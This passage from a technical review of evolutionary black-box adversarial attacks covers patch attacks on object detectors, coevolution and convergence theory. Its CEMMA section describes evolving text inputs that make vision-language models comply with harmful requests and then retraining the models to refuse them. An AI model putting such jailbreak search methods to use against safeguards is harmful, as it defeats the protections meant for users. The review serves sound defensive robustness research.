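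The study in the last row tests another way to reduce the search. Before evolution starts, the algorithm slides a coloured square across each aircraft, marks the region where the detector's confidence changes most, applies the best colour there, and repeats. Differential evolution then searches only the marked regions. This greedy first stage helped against the two YOLO detectors but hurt against Faster R-CNN, where it probably excluded good positions. Guo and colleagues suggest that Faster R-CNN's final scores are a poor guide to sensitive regions because the detector first proposes regions internally, in a step the attacker can't see.

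A less demanding version averages the key regions over many aircraft of the same type. On 306 twin-engine jets, three of the four squares had to stay in these shared regions and the fourth could go anywhere on the aircraft. Faster R-CNN then missed 99.3% of the jets, compared with 97.4% for free placement and 87.9% when each jet had its own key regions. The free square, the larger shared regions or both may have helped.

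### Counting queries and area together

A larger patch usually needs fewer queries, so either number alone can make an attack look efficient. MohajerAnsari and colleagues therefore report a joint cost for their attack, PatchBandit:

$$J = q_{med} \times a_{med},$$

where $q_{med}$ is the median number of queries and $a_{med}$ is the median share of the image that the patch covers.

PatchBandit attacks an object detector with a single patch but still has to coordinate the patch's position, content and size. In each round it chooses a position using a statistical model of which places have worked so far, then improves the patch's pixels there with an NES step. If progress stalls, it enlarges the patch. The attack succeeds if it lowers the detector's confidence in its original top class by at least 0.25 and to 0.10 or less. The table gives results for YOLOS, a transformer-based detector.

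| Version | Success | Median queries | Median area | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing patch | 59.1% | 290 | 8.3% | 24.1 |
| Growing patch, less patience | 60.8% | 47.5 | 14.8% | 7.0 |
| Fixed patch, 160 pixels wide | 55.4% | 35 | 14.8% | 5.2 |
| Fixed patch, 80 pixels wide | 36.0% | 200 | 3.7% | 7.4 |

The growing patch succeeds more often than either fixed patch, but it has the highest $J$. Because $J$ does not include the success rate, the small fixed patch looks three times as efficient as the growing one although it works on far fewer images. Halving the area also lowers the product as much as halving the queries does. An attacker may care more about making the patch less visible or, if each query is charged for, about using fewer queries.

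The figures for the other two detectors are unreliable. On YOLOv5, the paper gives the same attack a median of 1,079 queries in one table and 49 in another. The first table lists $J$ as 6.8, although 1,079 queries and an area of 8.3% give about 90. MohajerAnsari and colleagues use the 49 to claim a reduction of more than three orders of magnitude from an earlier attack's 110,000 queries. With 1,079, the reduction would be about a hundredfold, and the earlier attack had the harder task of making one patch for many images.

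They also conclude that placement is key to efficiency, but their test gives little support for the placement model. A simpler rule that ignored the features of each location succeeded on more images than the model did on YOLOv5 (78.9% against 77.5%) and YOLOS (61.3% against 59.1%), and on almost as many on Faster R-CNN (89.6% against 89.7%). This may be because PatchBandit keeps the same pixels when it moves the patch, so a good new position may look bad until the pixels have adapted to it.

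Plotting success against patch size avoids the problems of a single product. On YOLOS, the growing patch had succeeded on about 40% of images by the time it was 80 pixels wide, and its success rate levelled off near 60% at 160 pixels. On Faster R-CNN, the rate was 70% to 80% at 80 pixels. A separate curve for each query budget would let readers apply their own limits on both area and queries.

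## What happens when two populations evolve in response to each other?

In competitive coevolution, the model changes during the search, unlike in the attacks described so far. Attacks gain fitness by beating the current defender, and defenders gain fitness by resisting the current attacks, so progress on either side changes the other side's problem. Researchers also use "coevolution" when populations of two kinds of perturbation, such as text and image changes, evolve towards one attack on a fixed model. These populations share a goal, as do the parts of a single perturbation in cooperative coevolution.

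### Sorting networks and their parasites

The classic example of competitive coevolution is the search for short sorting networks in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990). A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which swaps two numbers if they are in the wrong order. A network for 16 numbers works if it sorts all 65,536 sequences of 16 zeros and ones.

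Hillis first evolved sorting networks on their own, scoring each by the share of test sequences it sorted. The best had 65 comparisons, while the best known network had 60. Most tests soon became too easy to separate good networks from bad ones, and the population settled on a few imperfect designs. He then added a second population of parasites, each a set of 10 to 20 test sequences, scored by how many of them the network at the same place on a grid failed to sort. When many networks shared a weakness, the parasites that exposed it became more common. With parasites, the best network had 61 comparisons.

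Hillis tried varying the tests over time and across the grid, but described only the parasites in detail, which leaves open whether tests that changed without evolving would have done as well. Pagie and Mitchell tested a similar question directly in *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*. They evolved simple rules to decide whether a string of 149 bits contained more zeros or more ones. Both versions scored each rule on nine strings per generation, and only the source of the strings differed. A sophisticated strategy emerged in 86 of 100 runs with coevolved strings, but in only two with new random strings in every generation.

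The coevolved strings had developed misleading blocks of identical bits, which defeated a crude strategy based on long runs. But the gap may overstate the benefit of coevolution. The random strings covered all proportions of zeros and ones evenly, so many were easy, while the final test used strings close to half zeros and half ones. Training on harder random strings might have worked better. Pagie and Mitchell also found evidence that coevolution could make the winning strategies less general.

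### Cycling, forgetting and loss of signal

A player can beat its current opponent without improving overall. Suppose an attacker and a defender are playing rock, paper, scissors, and they take turns switching to whatever beats the other's current choice.

| Step | Attacker | Defender | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | paper | rock | attacker |
| 2 | paper | scissors | defender |
| 3 | rock | scissors | attacker |
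| 4 | rock | paper | defender |
| 5 | scissors | paper | attacker |
| 6 | scissors | rock | defender |
| 7 | paper | rock | attacker |

Every switch turns a loss into a win, yet after six switches both sides are back where they started. This is called cycling, and it can happen whenever A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) calls this relation intransitive superiority, and *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) describes such relations as prevalent when populations coevolve. In the bit-counting task, the strings can swing between mostly zeros and mostly ones while the rules swing between always answering "zeros" and always answering "ones".

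The table also shows forgetting, in which a population loses an ability it once had. At step 5 the attacker plays scissors, which loses to the rock that the attacker beat at step 1. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025) uses three measures to detect this. Local progress is improvement against current opponents, historical progress is improvement against earlier ones, and global progress is improvement against all possible opponents. The paper estimates global progress with opponents from separate runs, which the evolving population has never met.

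Loss of signal, or disengagement, happens when one side wins every contest. If a model resists all 20 attacks in a population, every attack has zero wins and selection cannot rank them. The same happens to the defenders if every attack succeeds. Miconi and Channon, in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, eliminated the problem in tasks with continuous scores by comparing two members of one population against the same opponent. Selection can then still rank two failed attacks if, for example, their margins are 0.10 and 0.60. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) instead makes the parasites less severe and reports encouraging results on sorting networks.

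### Archives of past opponents

The usual remedy for cycling and forgetting is an archive of past opponents. In a "hall of fame", the algorithm stores the best individual from every generation and tests new candidates against a random sample of them. The quality-diversity archives described earlier serve a different purpose, which is to preserve variety within one population.

In the game above, suppose a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and the archive holds one rock and one paper. Against this archive, paper scores 1 in total, scissors 0 and rock −1, so selection prefers paper even if the current opponent plays paper and would lose to scissors. Once the archive holds all three moves equally, every move scores 0 and selection no longer favours cycling between them. The archive still can't produce a move that beats both of the others, because no such move exists. Archives are more useful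 when a defender can learn to resist several attacks at once, as a classifier often can.

As an archive grows, the search increasingly selects for success against old opponents rather than recent ones. If an algorithm draws ten opponents from an archive of 1,000, the newest champion has a 1% chance of being among them. Miconi and Channon describe earlier robot experiments in which a hall of fame produced steadier progress against past opponents. But in the more complex settings, robots evolved without one were better at beating the hall-of-fame robots than the reverse.

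Nolfi and Pagliuca compared four methods on simulated predator and prey robots. Three kept archives of old opponents. The fourth evolved candidates against some opponents and used the rest to reject changes that helped only against opponents the candidates had already met. All four made global progress in the long run, and the fourth did best. Storing old opponents therefore isn't the only way to prevent purely local improvement, and testing on opponents held back from training may work better.

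### CEMMA: evolving inputs and retraining the model

*Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (Shi, Yang et al., 2026) applied the idea to models that take both images and text. Its method, CEMMA, looks for inputs that make such a model comply with harmful requests, then trains the model to refuse them. The images stay fixed while the text evolves. A language model produces new candidates by rewriting and combining existing ones, and another model judges whether each response is relevant and harmful.

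The main experiment used 20 candidates and three generations. After each generation, CEMMA added the successful inputs to a cumulative archive, paired them with refusals, and fine-tuned the model on these pairs mixed with harmless conversations. Only successful candidates could be used to produce the next generation. If none succeeded, the search restarted from its initial pool, although the judge's six-point scale could have ranked some of the failures. As the model improves, the search is therefore more likely to have no signal to guide selection.

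In a separate test against a fixed model, 60 candidate attacks evolved for five generations. The share that succeeded rose from about 39% to a peak of between 57% and 79%, depending on the benchmark and the language model used for rewriting.

The defence results matter more here because Shi and colleagues included a control trained on the original, fixed set of attacks. Each table cell gives the attack success rates for the untrained model, the control and CEMMA.

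| Test attacks | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant Query, training benchmark | 14.3%, 0%, 0% | 88.9%, 50.0%, 10.0% |
| Relevant Query, held-out benchmark | 10.0%, 5.0%, 0% | 73.3%, 6.2%, 0% |
| VLGuard, held-out | 17.9%, 13.2%, 5.1% | 66.7%, 39.5%, 34.2% |

On three other test sets, the fixed attacks and CEMMA both reduced success to zero on both models. In the table, CEMMA did better than the control in five of the six comparisons and tied in the other, but the tests seem to have been very small. For Qwen3-VL-8B, success on held-out attacks was 7.69% for the control and 2.53% for CEMMA, consistent with 6 out of 78 and 2 out of 79. The VLGuard figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B are consistent with 15 and 13 out of 38. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

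Shi and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary use only by counting refusals of harmless requests, which doesn't show whether the quality of the answers changed. The untrained Qwen3-VL-8B refused 2.5%, and both trained versions refused none. Adding a defensive instruction at the time of use raised refusals to 40% for the control but only 7.5% for CEMMA, while the attack success rate was 1.25% for both. CEMMA's advantage is substantial if it holds up in a larger test.

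The search itself used few queries. Three generations of 20 candidates need at most 60 scored responses from the model, plus calls to the judge and the rewriting model. Shi and colleagues report neither computing time nor total expense, so the resources used for the three rounds of fine-tuning are unknown.

Their control shows that a fixed set of attacks achieves much of the gain, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a changing defender, because CEMMA's evolved training examples were also stronger and more varied. A closer control would evolve the same number of attacks against the original model and train on them afterwards. The final models were also tested only on benchmark attacks, not against a new evolutionary search. Evolution had sharply raised attack success against a fixed model, so low attack success on a benchmark is weak evidence that the retrained models would withstand such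 a search.

### Repeated patches and retraining

In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) optimised patches that hide people from the detector YOLOv10, retrained the detector on images containing the patches, optimised new patches against the retrained version, and repeated the process. The attacker has full access to the model and uses its gradients instead of evolutionary search. The experiment is still useful evidence, because cycling and forgetting depend on how the two sides respond to each other and can occur with any optimiser.

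The experiment varied whether each round produced one patch or three, and whether the detector trained on only the latest patches or on all patches so far. The second comparison directly tests the effect of an archive. With three new patches per round and no archive, each retrained detector resisted the patches it had just trained on, but the next detector did worse against those same patches. This forgetting disappeared when training included all earlier patches.

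Retraining hardly affected performance on clean images. Average precision, a measure of detection accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.59 for the original detector and 0.58 or 0.59 for the retrained ones listed. Plain grey patches lowered it to between 0.52 and 0.54, because any patch covers part of a person. In the simplest version, with one patch per round and no archive, adversarial patches lowered it by a further 0.10 on average. Archives and extra patches helped, but new patches still reduced average precision, and Bayer and colleagues conclude that this kind of training isn't enough by itself.

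Archives also affected how well the patches worked on other detectors. Bayer and colleagues tested the patches on 21 detectors that had received no such training. When the detector under attack had trained on an archive, patches from later rounds tended to be more effective on these other detectors than earlier ones, though the trend was uneven. Without an archive, later patches tended to be less effective, probably because they exploited peculiarities of the latest retrained detector.

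It is unclear whether alternating between making patches and retraining the detector was necessary. After five rounds of three patches, the archive holds 15, while the version without an archive trains on three at a time, so the archive's advantage could come partly from having more patches. A fair control would train one detector on 15 patches made against the original model, but Bayer and colleagues don't report one. At about 3.5 hours per patch, making those 15 would take about 53 hours on their hardware, no longer than the repeated process takes to make its training patches.

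### Text guidance and image perturbations

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Lin, Dong et al., 2026) describes CoEvoAttack, in which both populations work for the attacker. The attack tries to make a vision-language model mistake one object for another, such as a cat for a dog, in four tasks at once: captioning the image, detecting objects, naming the object in a region and locating a named object. It needs Florence-2's gradients and internal features, as well as the object's position, so it isn't a black-box attack on that model. Lin and colleagues then tested the resulting images on two other models, OFA and UnifiedIO-2, without using those models' gradients.

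The text population consists of nine vectors representing meanings close to the original class, "cat". They guide the image search but are never given to the model as a prompt. The search rewards perturbations that move the object's features towards "dog" and away from these nine vectors. The image population has nine perturbations, which are confined to the object and change each pixel value by at most 32/255. In each of 100 iterations, every perturbation takes a gradient step, the best three survive, and mutation and crossover produce the rest.

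The text population evolves first, for 20 steps using only the clean image, and its result then stays fixed while the image population evolves. Information passes only from the text search to the image search, so this is a two-stage search rather than coevolution in the usual sense.

The table gives results on Florence-2 with 3,000 images. All rows except the first confine the perturbation to the object.

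| Version | Fooled all four tasks | Fooled at least three |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack, whole image | 24.6% | 38.5% |
| Gradient attack | 31.1% | 44.4% |
| Text evolution only | 44.0% | 58.8% |
| Image evolution only | 41.4% | 58.5% |
| Both | 44.3% | 62.3% |

Evolving the text or the image alone helps, but adding image evolution to text evolution raises the rate of success on all four tasks at once by only 0.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The 3.5-point gain in success on at least three tasks is more convincing. The full attack also beat the best earlier method on the other two models, by 2 points on OFA and 10.5 on UnifiedIO-2. An appendix lists its success rate on all four Florence-2 tasks as 62.3% instead of 44.3%, apparently because the wrong column was copied. The correct figure reduces its lead over a gradient attack designed for naming regions from 20 points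 to 2.3.

Lin and colleagues also replaced the genetic algorithm on the image side with two other optimisers and kept everything else the same. The genetic algorithm fooled all four tasks on 44.3% of images, particle swarm optimisation on 41.1% and differential evolution on 39.1%. Text evolution alone, with no population of images, reached 44.0%, so adding an image population lowered this rate with either replacement. Differential evolution was the best of the three at changing captions and region names, and particle swarm optimisation was the best at changing locations.

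The gain from image evolution over a single gradient attack may also come from extra computation. Over 100 iterations, nine perturbations take 900 gradient steps, while one takes 100. Lin and colleagues prove that at least one of several random starts is more likely to land in a successful region than a single start, but this is the restart formula from earlier and applies equally to nine independent gradient attacks, which they don't report as a baseline.

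On the text side, the equivalent of a fixed opponent would be the original meaning of "cat", unchanged. The text fitness suggests that it would do almost as well. For a candidate $e$, the search maximises

$$-\left(|s(e,z)-s(e_0,z)| + \|e-e_0\|_2 + \beta\, s(e,e^+)\right),$$

where $s$ measures similarity, $z$ represents the object in the clean image, $e_0$ is the original class and $e^+$ the target class. At $e = e_0$, the first two terms are zero. If the vectors have length one, a small step of length $d$ adds $d$ to the second term and can reduce the third by at most about $\beta d$. Unless $\beta$ is greater than about 1, the best candidate is therefore the starting point. The search also limits every candidate to a distance of 0.05 from $e_0$, or less than 3 degrees. The benefit of text evolution may come mainly from pushing the image away from its original class, which a single fixed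 vector could do. The ablations remove the text side completely but never replace it with that vector.

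## Does the search converge, and to what?

A population-based search against a fixed model can converge in three senses. The candidates can become nearly identical, the best fitness can stop improving, or the search can reach either a local optimum or the global one, which no allowed change improves. A search often converges in one sense but not in another. For example, fifty candidates may cluster at a margin of 0.20 and stay there for 100 generations, even though a margin of −3 is available elsewhere within the limit.

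An attack requires none of the three. It succeeds once the margin falls below zero, which can happen while the candidates still differ widely and the fitness is still improving. The attacker therefore cares about the hitting time of a level set, the number of queries before the search first finds a candidate with a negative margin. Most proofs instead concern the approach to an optimum. *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy to a Critical Point* mentions one explicit bound on a hitting time, but it holds only for the sphere function, the simplest test problem in the field.

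### Proofs for simple evolution strategies

Most of the theory covers the strategy with one parent and one child, usually written (1+1)-ES, with a step size that adapts to hold the share of successes near a target such as one in five. The usual claim is that it converges linearly. *Convergence Rate of the (1+1)-Evolution Strategy with Success-Based Step-Size Adaptation* (2021) defines this as

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{1}{t}\log\frac{\|m_t-x^*\|}{\|m_0-x^*\|} = -A,$$

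where $m_t$ is the parent after $t$ steps, $x^*$ is the optimum and $A$ is a positive constant. The logarithm of the distance falls by about the same amount at every step, so each halving of the distance takes about as many queries as the one before.

Researchers have proved linear convergence for wider and wider classes of function. *Linear Convergence on Positively Homogeneous Functions* (Auger and Hansen, 2013) proves it for functions whose value scales with a fixed power of the distance from the optimum. *Global Linear Convergence of Evolution Strategies* (Akimoto, Auger and colleagues, 2020) extends the guarantee to a class that includes all smooth, strongly convex functions, which are bowl-shaped with limits on how sharply and how gently they curve. Because the strategy only compares function values, these results also hold after any transformation that preserves the ranking, such as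 taking a logarithm.

The rate depends on the number of variables, $d$. *Convergence rate of the (1+1)-evolution strategy on locally strongly convex functions* (2022) gives bounds on $A$ of the form $L/(dU)$, where $L$ is the gentlest curvature and $U$ the sharpest. The number of queries grows in proportion to $d$ and, in the worst case, to $U/L$. For quadratic functions the paper gives a tighter bound, $L/\mathrm{Tr}(H)$, where $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Suppose 999 of 1,000 directions have curvature 1 and one has curvature 100. Leaving out constant factors, the general bound is 1/100,000 and the quadratic one is 1/1,099, so a single steep direction slows the search far less than the general bound implies.

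A classifier's margin meets few of these conditions. It is not convex, and it has kinks where the runner-up class changes or a unit in the network switches on. For functions that are smooth but not convex, *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy* (2017) recounts a weaker guarantee that any point the search converges to is stationary, meaning the slope there is zero. Such a point may be a poor local optimum or a saddle. The guarantee also requires a continuous gradient, which the kinks rule out.

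There is less theory for NES. Schaul's *Natural Evolution Strategies Converge on Sphere Functions* gave the first convergence proof, which covers only sphere functions.

### The sphere function

The sphere function is $f(x) = \|x - x^*\|^2$. It has one optimum, no interactions and the same curvature in every direction, so it gives a favourable estimate of how long a search takes to approach an optimum.

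Let the parent be at distance $R$ from the optimum, and let the child be $x + \sigma u$, where $u$ has $d$ independent standard normal values. If $z$ is the component of $u$ that points towards the optimum, the child's squared distance is about $R^2 - 2R\sigma z + \sigma^2 d$. With $\sigma = sR/d$ and large $d$, the logarithm of the distance falls by $(sz - s^2/2)/d$. The search keeps the child only when this is positive, so the average fall per query is

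$$\frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\ sz - \tfrac{s^2}{2}\right)\right].$$

Progress is fastest when $s$ is about 1.22, which gives a fall of $0.202/d$ with about 27% of children succeeding. Doubling the step length from there would slow progress by about a third.

Halving the distance lowers its natural logarithm by 0.693, which takes $0.693/0.202 \times d$, or about $3.43d$, queries. That is about 516,000 queries for a 224 × 224 colour image ($d = 150{,}528$) and about 20,800 for the coarse grid used in the label-only attack on face recognition ($d = 6{,}075$).

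No search that learns only "better" or "worse" from each query could need far fewer queries. After $q$ such answers, it has at most $2^q$ possible end points. A ball with half the radius has $2^{-d}$ of the volume, so the search needs at least $2^d$ possible end points to come within half the original distance of an optimum that could be anywhere in the ball. That takes at least $d$ queries, and the simple strategy needs only 3.43 times as many. This limit does not apply to a search that uses the scores themselves. On the sphere, finite differences give the exact gradient in $2d$ queries, and one step of the right length along it ends at the optimum.

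### Why attacks succeed sooner

Square Attack needed an average of 73 queries against ResNet-50. On a sphere function of the same dimension, 73 queries would shorten the distance to the optimum by about 0.01%. At that rate, the attack can't have come close to the best perturbation, but it only had to find one that caused a misclassification.

A successful attack can be far from the optimum. In a hypothetical example, the margin, measured in raw scores, starts at 5, and moving every value to its limit in the right direction would lower it by 100, with each value contributing equally. If every value moves to its limit but only a share $p$ moves in the right direction, the margin falls by $100(2p-1)$. The attack therefore succeeds once $p$ passes 52.5%, compared with 100% at the optimum.

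If the values are independent, choosing directions at random will not get 52.5% of them right, because with 150,528 values the share that is right has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of only about 0.13 percentage points. A coarser search would have a better chance if neighboring values needed the same direction. With 192 blocks, and one correct direction for all the values in each block, a random choice for each block would pass 52.5% about a quarter of the time.

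The convergence rate matters more when an attack keeps shrinking the perturbation after it has succeeded, as label-only attacks do. On ImageNet, the Boundary Attack took an average of 1.2 million queries to converge, about eight for each colour value in the image.

### Consensus-based optimisation

Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, tested a method that makes its candidates agree by design. Consensus-based optimisation (CBO) keeps a set of candidates $x_1,\dots,x_N$, called particles, and computes a weighted average of their positions,

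$$c = \frac{\sum_n x_n e^{-\alpha f(x_n)}}{\sum_n e^{-\alpha f(x_n)}},$$

where $f$ is the quantity to minimise and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the better particles dominate. If three particles have values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and $\alpha = 5$, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each particle then moves towards $c$ and receives random noise in proportion to its distance from $c$. In the attack, the noise for each pixel value depends on the particle's distance from $c$ in that value alone.

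The noise fades as the particles gather, so they converge whether or not they have found a good solution. CBO theory shows that, under certain assumptions and with infinitely many particles, the weighted average approaches the global optimum as $\alpha$ grows, even for some nonconvex functions. An attack with 50 particles in thousands of dimensions is far from that limit.

A variant called consensus hopping moves every particle straight to $c$ and scatters it again with a fixed width $\tilde\sigma$. This turns the method into an evolution strategy with a round sampling distribution:

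$$c_{k+1} = c_k + \tilde\sigma\,\frac{\sum_n e^{-\alpha f(c_k+\tilde\sigma \xi_n)}\,\xi_n}{\sum_n e^{-\alpha f(c_k+\tilde\sigma \xi_n)}},$$

where the $\xi_n$ are standard normal vectors. NES also averages random directions, but weights them by the score itself instead of its exponential. Roith and colleagues prove that, with infinitely many samples and a smooth function, a step of either method equals a gradient step of size $\tau$ plus an error of order $\tau^{3/2}$. For step sizes $\tau_1, \tau_2, \dots$ that are small enough, it follows that

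$$\min_{k\le K}\|\nabla f(z_k)\|^2 \le C\,\frac{1+\sum_{k\le K}\tau_k^2}{\sum_{k\le K}\tau_k},$$

where $z_k$ is the centre of the distribution at step $k$ and $C$ is a constant. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the right side goes to zero, so the search passes through points where the slope is as close to zero as desired. With constant steps, the bound levels off at a height proportional to the step size.

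This is convergence to a stationary point, not necessarily to the best perturbation, and it can be slow. With $\tau_k$ proportional to $k^{-0.6}$, the bound falls only as $K^{-0.4}$, so making it ten times smaller takes about 316 times as many steps. The paper prints an exponent of −0.6, but its own inequality gives −0.4. Roith and colleagues leave open the case of finitely many samples, which includes every actual attack. The proof also leaves out the perturbation limit, and a search that ends at that limit usually stops where the slope is not zero.

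In their experiments, NES and consensus hopping performed almost identically, as the analysis predicts. The table gives the failure rate, followed by the mean and median number of queries for successful attacks. Each attack had an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.05 and could use at most 10,000 queries. The CIFAR-10 attacks were targeted and searched over every pixel value, while the ImageNet attacks were untargeted and used a coarse grid. CMA-ES used a diagonal covariance matrix on CIFAR-10 and a full one on ImageNet.

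| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, Inception-v3 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0%, 1,823, 1,786 | 1.6%, 1,388, 1,072 | 0.2%, 1,044, 715 |
| Consensus hopping | 0%, 1,833, 1,837 | 1.6%, 1,390, 1,123 | 0.2%, 1,044, 715 |
| CBO | 0%, 494, 310 | 1.5%, 417, 120 | 0.1%, 250, 70 |
| CMA-ES | 0%, 840, 645 | 0.8%, 630, 259 | 0.0%, 270, 143 |

CBO clearly beats NES here, but part of its lead may come from batch size, since it queries only 10 of its 50 particles per step while NES queries 50 candidates. Its lead over CMA-ES on ImageNet is smaller than it looks in the table. If each failed attack counts as 10,000 queries, CBO averages about 560 queries on Inception-v3 and CMA-ES about 705, while on ResNet-50 they average 259 and 270. The ImageNet figures for CMA-ES come from Meunier and colleagues' paper, which used different images. On VGG16, CBO's median was 10 queries, or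 one batch, which suggests that random starting noise was enough to fool the model on at least half of the images.

CBO performed worst of the methods compared in targeted attacks on ImageNet, possibly because its particles converge too early. Once they match in some pixel value, the noise in that value vanishes and the search stops exploring it. This does little harm when successful perturbations are common, but a lot when they are rare.

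### Where cooperative coevolution stops

A search that changes one group of variables at a time has a stopping point of its own. Duan, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Coevolution for Non-Separable Large-Scale Black-Box Optimization*, describe it with a term from game theory, a pure Nash equilibrium. Treat each group as a player, and let all the players share one objective. A solution $x$ is an equilibrium if, for every group $g$ and every alternative $x'_g$,

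$$f(x_g, x_{\text{rest}}) \le f(x'_g, x_{\text{rest}}).$$

At an equilibrium, no group can improve the result on its own. Every global optimum is an equilibrium, because no change can improve it, but an equilibrium need not be even a local optimum. The search can reach a bad equilibrium through relative overgeneralisation, in which it settles on parts that work well with average partners.

Duan and colleagues prove that equilibria and global optima coincide when the function is convex and has a continuous gradient on an open region, even if the function isn't separable. If each variable is its own group, the slope along every variable is zero at an equilibrium. The whole gradient is then zero, which for a convex function means the point is a global optimum. An equilibrium with larger groups is still an equilibrium after the groups are split into single variables, so the same conclusion follows.

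Reaching the optimum may still take a very long time. On test functions with overlapping groups, earlier experiments had ended far from the optimum after 3 million evaluations. When Duan and colleagues allowed 30 million, the search behaved as the theorem predicts. The theory also assumes that the search solves each group's problem completely before moving to the next, which an attack with 10,000 queries cannot do.

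The guarantee can fail even for convex functions if they have kinks. Take $f(a,b) = 2|a-b| + |a+b|$, which has its minimum of 0 at (0, 0). At (1, 1) the value is 2. Lowering $a$ alone to 0.9 gives 0.2 + 1.9 = 2.1, and raising it also increases $f$. The same holds for $b$, so the search is stuck there, as it would be at any other point where $a = b$. Margins also have kinks, but whether these kinks trap attacks in the same way is unknown.

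A decision boundary creates the same problem in label-only attacks such as Occam. Suppose the model gives the wanted label when $a + b \ge 1$, and the attack minimises the distance of $(a,b)$ from (0, 0). The nearest successful point is (0.5, 0.5), at a distance of 0.71. From (1, 0), lowering $a$ alone loses the label and changing $b$ alone increases the distance, so the search stops at a distance of 1, which is 41% too far, even though the boundary is flat. The search can move along the boundary only by changing both variables at once, which requires putting them in the same group. Occam can redraw its groups during the search, which can let it get past such points. To address the problem, Duan and colleagues run a version of CMA-ES on all the variables alongside the grouped searches.

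### Many optima, or one connected region?

Zarzecki and Arabas base their claim that attacks face many local optima on repeated runs that ended in different places. Their search also changes one value at a time. It raises randomly chosen pixel values in small steps until the model misclassifies the image, then uses binary search to shrink each changed value in turn as far as the wrong label allows. (The paper gives the number of runs per image as 1,000 in some places and 100 in others.)

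This search would end at many different points even if the successful perturbations formed a single region with a flat edge. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, each of which lowers the margin by 0.1 when fully changed, and the starting margin is just under 0.5. Any five pixels are enough, which gives about 75 million different end points. The shrinking phase can't bring them together because it changes one value at a time, so it stops at the kind of equilibrium just described, where no single value can shrink. This is a much weaker property than being a local optimum.

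The comparison of seven optimisers, each with a population of 500, is also weaker evidence about convergence than it seems. Each cell of the table gives the success rate and the mean count at the first success on CIFAR-10, at a limit of 0.1 per value.

| Optimiser | No size penalty | Penalty weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 24.68%, 1.0 | 61.04%, 11.2 |
| Differential evolution | 28.57%, 1.0 | 59.74%, 14.9 |
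| JADE | 27.27%, 1.0 | 50.65%, 8.9 |
| SHADE | 25.97%, 1.0 | 40.26%, 6.3 |
| SADE | 28.57%, 1.0 | 37.66%, 11.8 |
| Grey wolf optimiser | 1.30%, 1.0 | 32.47%, 16.4 |
| INFO | 25.97%, 1.0 | 25.97%, 1.1 |

SHADE and SADE, like JADE, are self-adapting forms of differential evolution. The grey wolf optimiser moves candidates towards the best few, and INFO moves them using weighted averages.

Without the penalty, the mean count is 1.0 in every setting that had any success, on both data sets, except for INFO on ImageNet at a limit of 0.2, where it is 1.1. The paper describes this as a count of queries, but it is more probably a count of generations, because it is hard to believe that the first random candidate worked in every successful run. The number of images is also an inference. The CIFAR-10 rates are multiples of 1/77, which implies about 77 images, compared with about 20 for ImageNet. These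 rates also imply one recorded result per image, although the paper describes 100 runs for each.

If the count means generations, evolution without the penalty barely improved on the random starting population. It is then odd that a penalty on size, which does not reward misclassification, raised the genetic algorithm's success rate from 25% to 61%. A fault in the runs or in the recording of successes could explain this. The paper calls INFO query-efficient, but a count near 1 more likely means that INFO found hardly anything after its random start.

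Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MoCo-EA*, report what looks like the opposite finding, that successful perturbations are connected. Theirs is a white-box study. They ran a gradient attack twice on one image from different random starts and joined the two successful perturbations $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ by a curve,

$$B(t) = (1-t)^2\delta_1 + 2(1-t)t\,\delta_c + t^2\delta_2,$$

with $t$ running from 0 to 1. They adjusted the control point $\delta_c$ by gradient steps so that the whole curve would fool the model, then tested 50 points along it. At least 99.9% of the points succeeded on average, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and under all three norms they tried.

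For a single image, the curve was hardly necessary. On ImageNet, every point tested on the straight lines between the two perturbations fooled the model under $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ limits, as did 97.6% of points under $L_1$, which limits the sum of the changes. The curve helped when the two perturbations came from different images and every point had to fool the model on both. In that case, 12% to 37% of points on straight lines succeeded, compared with 99% or more on curves. Each setting had only 25 cases, and the single-image cases were all pictures of cats. Kim and colleagues offer a geometric intuition for the connected paths but no proof.

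The two findings are compatible because a connected region of successful perturbations can contain many local optima of a given objective. The studies also sampled different parts of the region. The gradient attack continues for 40 steps and usually ends well inside the region, where a straight line is likely to stay within it. Zarzecki and Arabas's search stops at the edge and then moves back along it, so its end points show the edge's shape but give little evidence about whether the interior is connected.

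Neither study examines the local optima that would stop an attack, which are those where the margin is still positive. All of Kim and colleagues' end points are successful attacks, and Zarzecki and Arabas's search is designed to end at one. Local optima inside a successful region do not matter to an attacker, who is finished on reaching any part of it. Failed runs are more informative, such as those of Qiu and colleagues' one-child strategy, which tended to succeed early or not at all.

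Kim and colleagues also built an evolutionary attack in which the curve replaces ordinary crossover. On CIFAR-10 under an $L_\infty$ limit, it succeeded on every image with a mean of 628 forward evaluations, while an ordinary genetic algorithm succeeded on 93.3% with a mean of 12,329. They attribute this to the geometry of the curve, but every crossover also includes five gradient steps. On ImageNet under the same kind of limit, the attack always succeeded after one generation, starting from random noise, and the gradient steps alone could explain that. Comparing the attack with a gradient-free search therefore reveals little about crossover.

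### How few queries could any attack need?

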